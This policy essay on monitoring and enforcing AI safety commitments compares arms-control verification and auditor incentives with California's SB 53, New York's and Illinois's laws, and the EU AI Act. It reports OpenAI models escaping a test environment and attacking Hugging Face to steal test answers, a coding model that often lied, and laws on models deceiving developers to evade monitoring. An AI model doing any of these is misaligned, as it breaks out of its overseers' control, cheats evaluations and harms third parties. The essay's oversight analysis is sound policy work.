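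Soviet leaders could not check Nixon's promise either, and they may not have believed it. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, two historians of the Soviet programme, think the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. A country that keeps its promise may still fail to reassure a rival that cannot check it.

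From 1995, governments negotiated a biological weapons protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and admit visitors to some of them. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley explained why in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and almost any sizeable one could do weapons work. Chemical weapons were easier to monitor because their main ingredients came from a limited number of recognisable plants. Mahley also warned that visits would endanger companies' production secrets and American defences against biological attack.

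These last two concerns fit the trade-off, but Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information. Coe and Vaynman's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that enough access would always reveal cheating. If Mahley was right, the protocol would have failed even if nobody had any legitimate secrets to protect.

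Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections only had to make a government less confident that it could hide a weapons programme, not find everything. That is a good answer when the gain from cheating is modest. In the numerical example, monitors who miss more than half of all attempts to cheat can still deter them. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the final talks to oppose the text. They also quote Elisa Harris, who coordinated policy on biological weapons under President Clinton, as saying that his administration would have "embraced" it.

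### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking apart, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992. No treaty covered these pledges, and neither side sent inspectors to check them.

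Washington and Moscow together withdrew thousands of weapons, much faster than treaty negotiations usually allow. Neither had much reason to cheat. The United States had less use for short-range weapons in Europe after the Soviet alliance there dissolved, and the leaders in Moscow wanted to move theirs out of unstable republics and put them under guard. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs little monitoring when the parties would not gain much by cheating.

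Satellites could observe bases and launchers, and allied governments knew when American units on their territory gave up their weapons. But outsiders could not count the Russian warheads, which are small and kept in closed bunkers, and inspecting them closely might have revealed how they worked. In 2004, American officials still doubted that Russia had done everything it promised.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model has the same strengths and weaknesses. The company could act without waiting for its rivals to agree. They will notice if it releases no new model for a while, but they can't see how it is using its computers. Rivals also have more reason to keep training than Moscow had to leave warheads in unstable republics.

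### Missile exports

In April 1987, seven governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common guidelines for exporting missiles. Under the guidelines, members should almost always refuse to sell a complete missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more, and should consider sales of many less sensitive parts case by case. The guidelines are not a treaty, and they have no inspectors or court. Each government applies them through its own export licensing system.

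A 1990 American law requires the president to sanction foreign companies that knowingly trade in the listed technology in certain ways. Depending on what it sold, such a company can lose American government contracts and export licences, typically for two years. The law generally exempts sales authorised by a government that follows the guidelines, which gives other countries a reason to follow them too. In 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan. It lifted the sanctions the next year, after China, which was not a member, promised to observe the guidelines.

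Each government can see its own exporters' licence applications, but it needs intelligence agencies to find out about other countries' sales. Those agencies can track shipments and watch test launches but may not know what is in a crate. In 1993 the United States again imposed sanctions over Chinese transfers to Pakistan, but only for missile technology, because officials disagreed about whether China had delivered complete missiles. No neutral body could settle the matter. The country that imposes the penalty also judges the evidence, and it may overlook a violation when acting would harm its diplomacy.

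### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

Releasing an AI model publicly is a little like testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, because everyone can see that it has happened and many people can examine the result. A model that a company uses only internally is more like an underground test. A safety rule that applied only to public releases would be easier to check, but companies could keep their most dangerous models for internal use, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

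Outsiders have four main sources of information about what a developer is doing.

| Source | What outsiders can learn | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Which tests and safeguards the company says it has used | Whether the account is accurate and complete |
| Tests before release | What a model can do, within the time and access the company allows | How the company trained the model, or how staff use other models internally |
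| Incident reports | Accidents and security breaches that the company noticed and reported | Those it missed or decided not to report |
| Computing use | How many chips a data centre holds and roughly how much power it draws | What the chips are computing, and with what methods |

In 2025, expert advisers to California proposed that developers disclose more about subjects including risks and how companies reduce them, cybersecurity, tests before release, effects after release, and the sources of training data (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Anyone can check whether a report covers these subjects, but checking whether a company's security is as good as the report says requires access to its staff and computers. The experts also called third-party risk assessments essential.

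Tests before release mean that governments don't have to rely entirely on a company's own description of its model. The American and British government institutes can run their own tests, but only on the version the developer gives them. Incident reports cover what happens after a test, although a company can report only what it has noticed. Some laws now require these reports, so companies have less choice about what to disclose.

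Large data centres are the closest thing in AI to battleships, because they take a long time to build and are visible from space. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China use these features to enforce a limit on AI training. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction.

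Under their proposal, no one could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and inspections, and track new ones from the factory.

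Inspectors need to do more than count chips, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to run an old one for customers. The interwar governments had a similar problem with aircraft factories. Scher and colleagues therefore propose first giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. They acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information and that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

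### How much inspection would expose

An inspector could endanger the secrecy of an AI company's model weights and training methods. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it. Training methods are harder to protect, because an inspector will remember any useful idea they understood. Even a report of how many chips a company uses for each purpose could let rivals infer its plans. Mahley raised the same concern about drug companies, whose production capacity can reveal how much they expect to sell.

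American and Soviet negotiators reduced a similar problem in the 1980s. They wanted to ban one class of nuclear missile, but a Soviet factory that had made a banned missile also made a permitted one that looked much like it. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. Its engineers instead devised a sensor for the factory's exit that could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

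Monitors of AI could also collect only what they need to answer a particular question. Outside testers can work on a company's computers and take away their results but not the model's weights. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on chips will eventually show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one, so that inspectors can visit less often. These methods work best for narrow questions, but an auditor judging whether a company's whole approach to safety is sound will need to read internal documents and talk to staff.

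Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party that sees everything but reports only whether a country is keeping the agreement. Both sides have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out. They might not, because spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Chinese and American developers would probably distrust testers from each other's governments for the same reason.

The comparison with arms control is less discouraging within one country, because a legislature can order a company to admit inspectors, which the United States could not do to the Soviet Union. The legislature can also punish inspectors who leak what they see, and American federal employees already risk prison for disclosing trade secrets they learn at work. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential records under rules of this kind. A company's objection that inspection would expose its secrets is therefore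 mostly a reason for strict rules on access. Between rival countries, where no authority can impose such rules, the same objection could prevent an agreement.

### Auditors the company pays

Most outside checks of frontier AI do not yet rely on legal powers. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new profession of AI evaluators, who audit systems on behalf of the companies that build them. Under the White House Accord, each company also hires its own external auditor.

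Even an evaluator that charges nothing may depend on the company's money. METR used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for running a model, to investigate the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paid for the tokens, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). At that price, a non-profit evaluator may struggle to pay for a thorough inquiry on its own, and a company could decline to fund the next one. The payment does not show that METR softened its findings.

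An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to a random group of plants. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

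Regulators could copy the first two changes for AI by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

Auditors also need enough access to find problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from the lowest, an audit of a system over a limited period, to the highest, continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A scale like this would let readers tell how much an audit had covered. The companies promised the White House that they would "hire an external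 auditor" by 31 December, but that could mean an audit at any of the four levels or something weaker.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed two bills on outside assessment, according to CIO Dive. One sets out how verification organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and Stan reports that the state is to certify these organisations by 2028. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Such standards could exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but auditors would still have an incentive to please clients who choose and pay them.

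The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), examines how California should carry out SB 53. In a "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The report argues that this helps legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. It also concludes that California needs stronger outside assessment and enough information about serious incidents.

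This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology, but the government needs people who can tell when a company's evidence is weak. Few people have that expertise, and they move between companies, research groups and government. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic, one of its advisers at OpenAI, and another writer at the California Office of Emergency Services. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, so the moves are not evidence of bias, but they suggest that barring auditors who have ever worked for a developer would exclude many of the people best able to do the job.

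A good auditor also needs someone to act on the findings. In Gujarat, the pollution reports went to a regulator that could shut a plant down. Under the Accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

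## Laws that build on the companies' own frameworks and codes

Legislatures can build AI safety rules on existing voluntary commitments. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The European Union imposed general duties on developers, then had independent experts draft a detailed code that companies may sign to show they meet those duties. Both approaches let public authorities punish conduct that previously broke only a voluntary commitment. The main difference is that developers write their own frameworks under the state laws, while independent experts drafted the EU code.

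### Whom SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer.

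SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most powerful models and not be subject to them, although it would still have to report serious incidents.

The compute threshold may also miss important models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If that count includes all training after the initial run, the law does not require the company's framework to cover those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

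SB 53 is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
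- evade the control of its developer or user.

### The duty to follow a published framework

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights and incident response. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

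The words "comply with" turn the company's promises into legal duties, but the act sets no minimum for what the company must promise. The company has to explain how it defines its thresholds, for example, but can set them wherever it likes. Suppose a city council ordered every restaurant to post a policy on storing fish and obey it, without specifying a temperature. An inspector could fine a restaurant that promised five degrees and kept its fish at eight, but would have trouble fining one that promised to keep its fish "suitably cool".

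A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The act doesn't clearly require the developer to publish a change before acting on it. A developer could arguably adopt a looser rule on 1 March, release a model under it the next day and publish the rule on 31 March.

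Developers must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

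A separate clause bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. No such exemption applies to breaking the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might still owe a penalty.

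SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation or a substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously and send them monthly updates on the company's response.

### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

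1. unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour.

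The first three require serious harm to have happened already. Only the fourth can work as an early warning.

The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet a federal reporting standard instead of California's if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. That standard can be a guidance document. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the guidance violates SB 53, so nonbinding federal guidance could gain legal force through state law.

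Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and depend on its severity. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical 2026 essay by Gallagher, put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade a company to follow its framework if doing so would delay a profitable model by a week. The publicity of a lawsuit and the prospect of penalties for several violations may matter more.

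### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), dropped this prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what legislators had first approved, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

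The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 but asks for more detail and gives the state more administrative power. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, write rules to implement it and charge large developers for its costs. The office may also consider requiring more disclosure. A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of those costs. This requirement is closer to registration than licensing because the company doesn't have to show that its models are safe.

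Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, and report any significant departures from the law's framework and disclosure rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

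| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million in an earlier version of the bill |

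The Illinois penalties come from the text the General Assembly considered before the final act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the state's start dates. It also describes the three laws as in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The texts mostly support the description of a national standard, because they define a frontier model and catastrophic risk in almost the same words, so one framework could probably satisfy all three states.

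Illinois's audits address one weakness of the White House Accord, which doesn't require anyone to publish an auditor's findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. A company with a vague framework could therefore receive a clean report without having done much.

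### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

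Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that the release broke SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent a model with High cyber abilities from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

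OpenAI had already answered in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that all internal use of a model with High cyber abilities required these safeguards. It had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and a spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

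This defence depends on a test of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI concedes in the system card that it lacked robust evaluations of this and relied on substitutes. The card also reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Government experts were directing that work, so it doesn't prove that the model could operate alone, but it makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain.

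OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project has read the framework correctly, OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it met the requirement anyway.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI conceded that readers could understand it differently, which also helps the critics, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its published framework, and the framework did not include OpenAI's narrower meaning. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its interpretation on the day of release, and a court might give some weight to what the company meant.

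The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it would enforce the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The allegation has led to no publicly known penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

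### A hack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board connected with the attack, and 700 joined in. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

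The models reportedly worked independently for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston said the models clearly had the long-range autonomy OpenAI had found missing in February. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston conceded the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones in this attack might not qualify.

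At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind of reportable incident seems a closer fit, since the models got around OpenAI's controls, but the state would have had to show that the models deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to report one of the most serious known failures of control over AI models.

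California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also called the company a public nuisance in the lawsuit (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

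### Why companies may promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer. Suppose a company gains 3 points of trust from customers and staff by including a specific promise in its framework, and there is a 20% chance that it will later break the promise. If it would lose 5 points of reputation for a breach, the expected loss is 1 point, so the promise is worth making. If the law adds a penalty equivalent to 15 points, the expected loss rises to 4 and the company does better by leaving the promise out. A larger penalty would make this problem worse unless the law also required the promise.

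Anthropic's documents are the best evidence that this is happening. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports that the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. The framework defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, so in February 2026 the company was able to drop its commitment to pause without changing the document it had written for the law.

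Anthropic has said that a separate voluntary policy lets it go beyond what the law requires. This is reasonable, because a company that had to put every ambitious plan in a binding document might publish fewer plans. SB 53 still partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to follow a safeguard, but not for openly deleting it from the policy.

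It is harder to show that the law caused other companies to write less. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so competition may explain those changes. One xAI case shows why a company might avoid precise promises. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. If a company did the same today under SB 53, the attorney general, like anyone else, could compare the model's score with the published threshold.

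Companies also have some control over when their disclosure duties apply. A developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new safety report. In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, but later said it had done additional evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

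Minimum standards would address the problem more directly than audits or larger fines. Gallagher suggests that an independent body write them under government supervision, like the body that sets accounting standards for American companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to keep up. These positions are compatible if legislators require a standard and leave experts to write and update it. California could also do more with the law it has, since the Carnegie report on SB 53 treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state must still make.

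### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make their most capable models safer, whether or not they have promised to. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU. Companies must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect.

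Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks, although it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold because of its abilities or number of users. These rules could cover many models below SB 53's threshold.

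A company with such a model must:

1. evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks;
3. record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties bind a company even if it promises nothing in its own framework. But "adequate" and "without undue delay" are general standards, so a company cannot easily tell from the act alone whether it has done enough.

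### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from around a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. On 1 August, the Commission and representatives of the member states endorsed it as an adequate way for companies to show they comply with the act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for companies whose models carry systemic risk.

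Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It sends any new version within five business days. The company must assess at least the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if the risks stay within that level. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release, and brings in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

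These provisions put the Seoul promise to stop development into a code backed by a statute. The company still proposes its own thresholds, but the AI Office can see them and object that they leave too much risk under the act. California's attorney general can enforce a threshold but cannot reject one under SB 53 for being too high.

The code also sets stricter deadlines for reporting incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for certain other serious harms. The attack on Hugging Face would plausibly count as a cybersecurity breach, although nobody was hurt.

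### What signing gains a company

A company that signs the code can point to it when the Commission asks how it complies with the act, while a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other companies may receive more requests for information. It may also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine. However, following the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the act.

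OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The leading Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories.

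Meta must still comply with the act despite refusing to sign the code, and a signatory that leaves the code still has the same duties. No single company can rewrite the code. The European arrangement is therefore harder to weaken than SB 53, although companies can still lobby to loosen the code when the authorities revise it.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, including its source code. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that may be dangerous.

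The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. It can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, so the first large case may take years to resolve.

The act also lets a company offer specific steps to reduce a systemic risk that the Commission has found. The Commission can then make this voluntary offer legally binding and close the matter. As under SB 53, the company helps write the rule, but here the regulator can refuse a weak offer.

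### South Korea's law

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet other criteria to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to maintain a process for handling safety incidents. The EU also imposes a duty to reduce risk. Developers must report the results to South Korea's science ministry, which can investigate violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), much smaller than California's, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

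### Scoring the state laws and the EU system

| Measure | California, New York and Illinois | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High: companies must publish a framework and comply with it | High for the act; low for the code, which companies may decline |
| Precision | High for deadlines and paperwork, low for how safe a model must be | Moderate: the code fills in the act's general duties, but companies propose their own risk levels |
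| Delegation | Moderate: attorneys general can seek penalties in court, and New York's office can write rules | High: the Commission can investigate, fine and order a recall |
| Monitoring | Moderate: public reports, confidential summaries and incident reports, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Moderate to high: unredacted frameworks, model reports and access for official evaluators |

In Abbott and colleagues' scheme, the EU system is close to the original European competition rules, which the Commission and the courts clarified case by case. They could clarify what counts as an "adequate" level of cybersecurity in the same way, provided the Commission has enough technical staff to challenge a company's evidence.

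US states have given their enforcers a weaker legal basis than the EU has. A California court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant in February, but OpenAI could then replace the disputed sentence. A ruling on the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk would apply to every company that offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, including those that never signed the code.

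## How contracts, budgets and courts can make a pledge binding

A voluntary standard can gain force even if no legislature regulates its industry. A government can require its own departments to follow the standard and can write it into contracts with suppliers. Courts can compare a company's conduct with what careful competitors do, or hold the company to what it told customers and investors. These routes matter most in the United States, where Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety.

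### The Cybersecurity Framework

By the early 2010s, hackers were stealing customer records and trade secrets from American companies, which had no consistent rules for protecting them. In 2013 President Obama ordered NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidance, which it published in February 2014 as the Cybersecurity Framework. The framework sorts security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and gives organisations a shared vocabulary for managing risk, but it sets no minimum level of security. Congress confirmed NIST's role later that year and kept the framework voluntary.

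*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how federal audits then came to use the framework. An older law already required federal agencies to secure their computers. Each agency had a chief information officer in charge of this work and an inspector general who audited it every year. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit measures under the framework's five functions. No law or order required this, but agencies now had a reason to organise their security around the framework, because auditors would grade them by it.

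In May 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required agencies to use the framework and made their heads accountable for cyber risk. Agencies had 90 days to report their risks and plans for applying the framework. The budget office could then flag or cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly. The order was easy to carry out because agencies already had the staff, audits and vocabulary.

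The order applied only to federal agencies, but Liu describes the framework spreading to companies through government contracts. Contracts tend to need more precise wording than the framework offers. For example, the main security clause in defence contracts cites a separate NIST document with 110 specific requirements. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that falsely claims to meet such a clause can owe three times the government's losses. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity.

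State legislatures then gave companies another reason to follow the framework. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued by customers over a data breach has a defence if it can prove that its security programme reasonably conformed to the framework or another recognised standard. Utah and Iowa passed similar laws, while Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. None of these states requires a company to adopt the framework, but a company that ignores it gives up some protection in court.

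### The privacy bill that found no sponsor

The Obama administration tried something similar with personal data. Its 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights set out seven principles, which companies and consumer groups were supposed to turn into voluntary codes of conduct. Obama promised to work with Congress to put the principles "into law".

In 2015 the administration published a draft bill that would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the principles. Industry groups said it would hold back innovation. Consumer advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. Nobody in Congress sponsored the bill, so it was never formally introduced.

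Liu attributes the different outcomes mainly to purchasing power. The Cybersecurity Framework became mandatory only for organisations that the executive branch already controlled through budgets and contracts. The privacy principles were meant for companies across the economy, and the government "isn't Facebook's customer and doesn't fund Google's IT budget".

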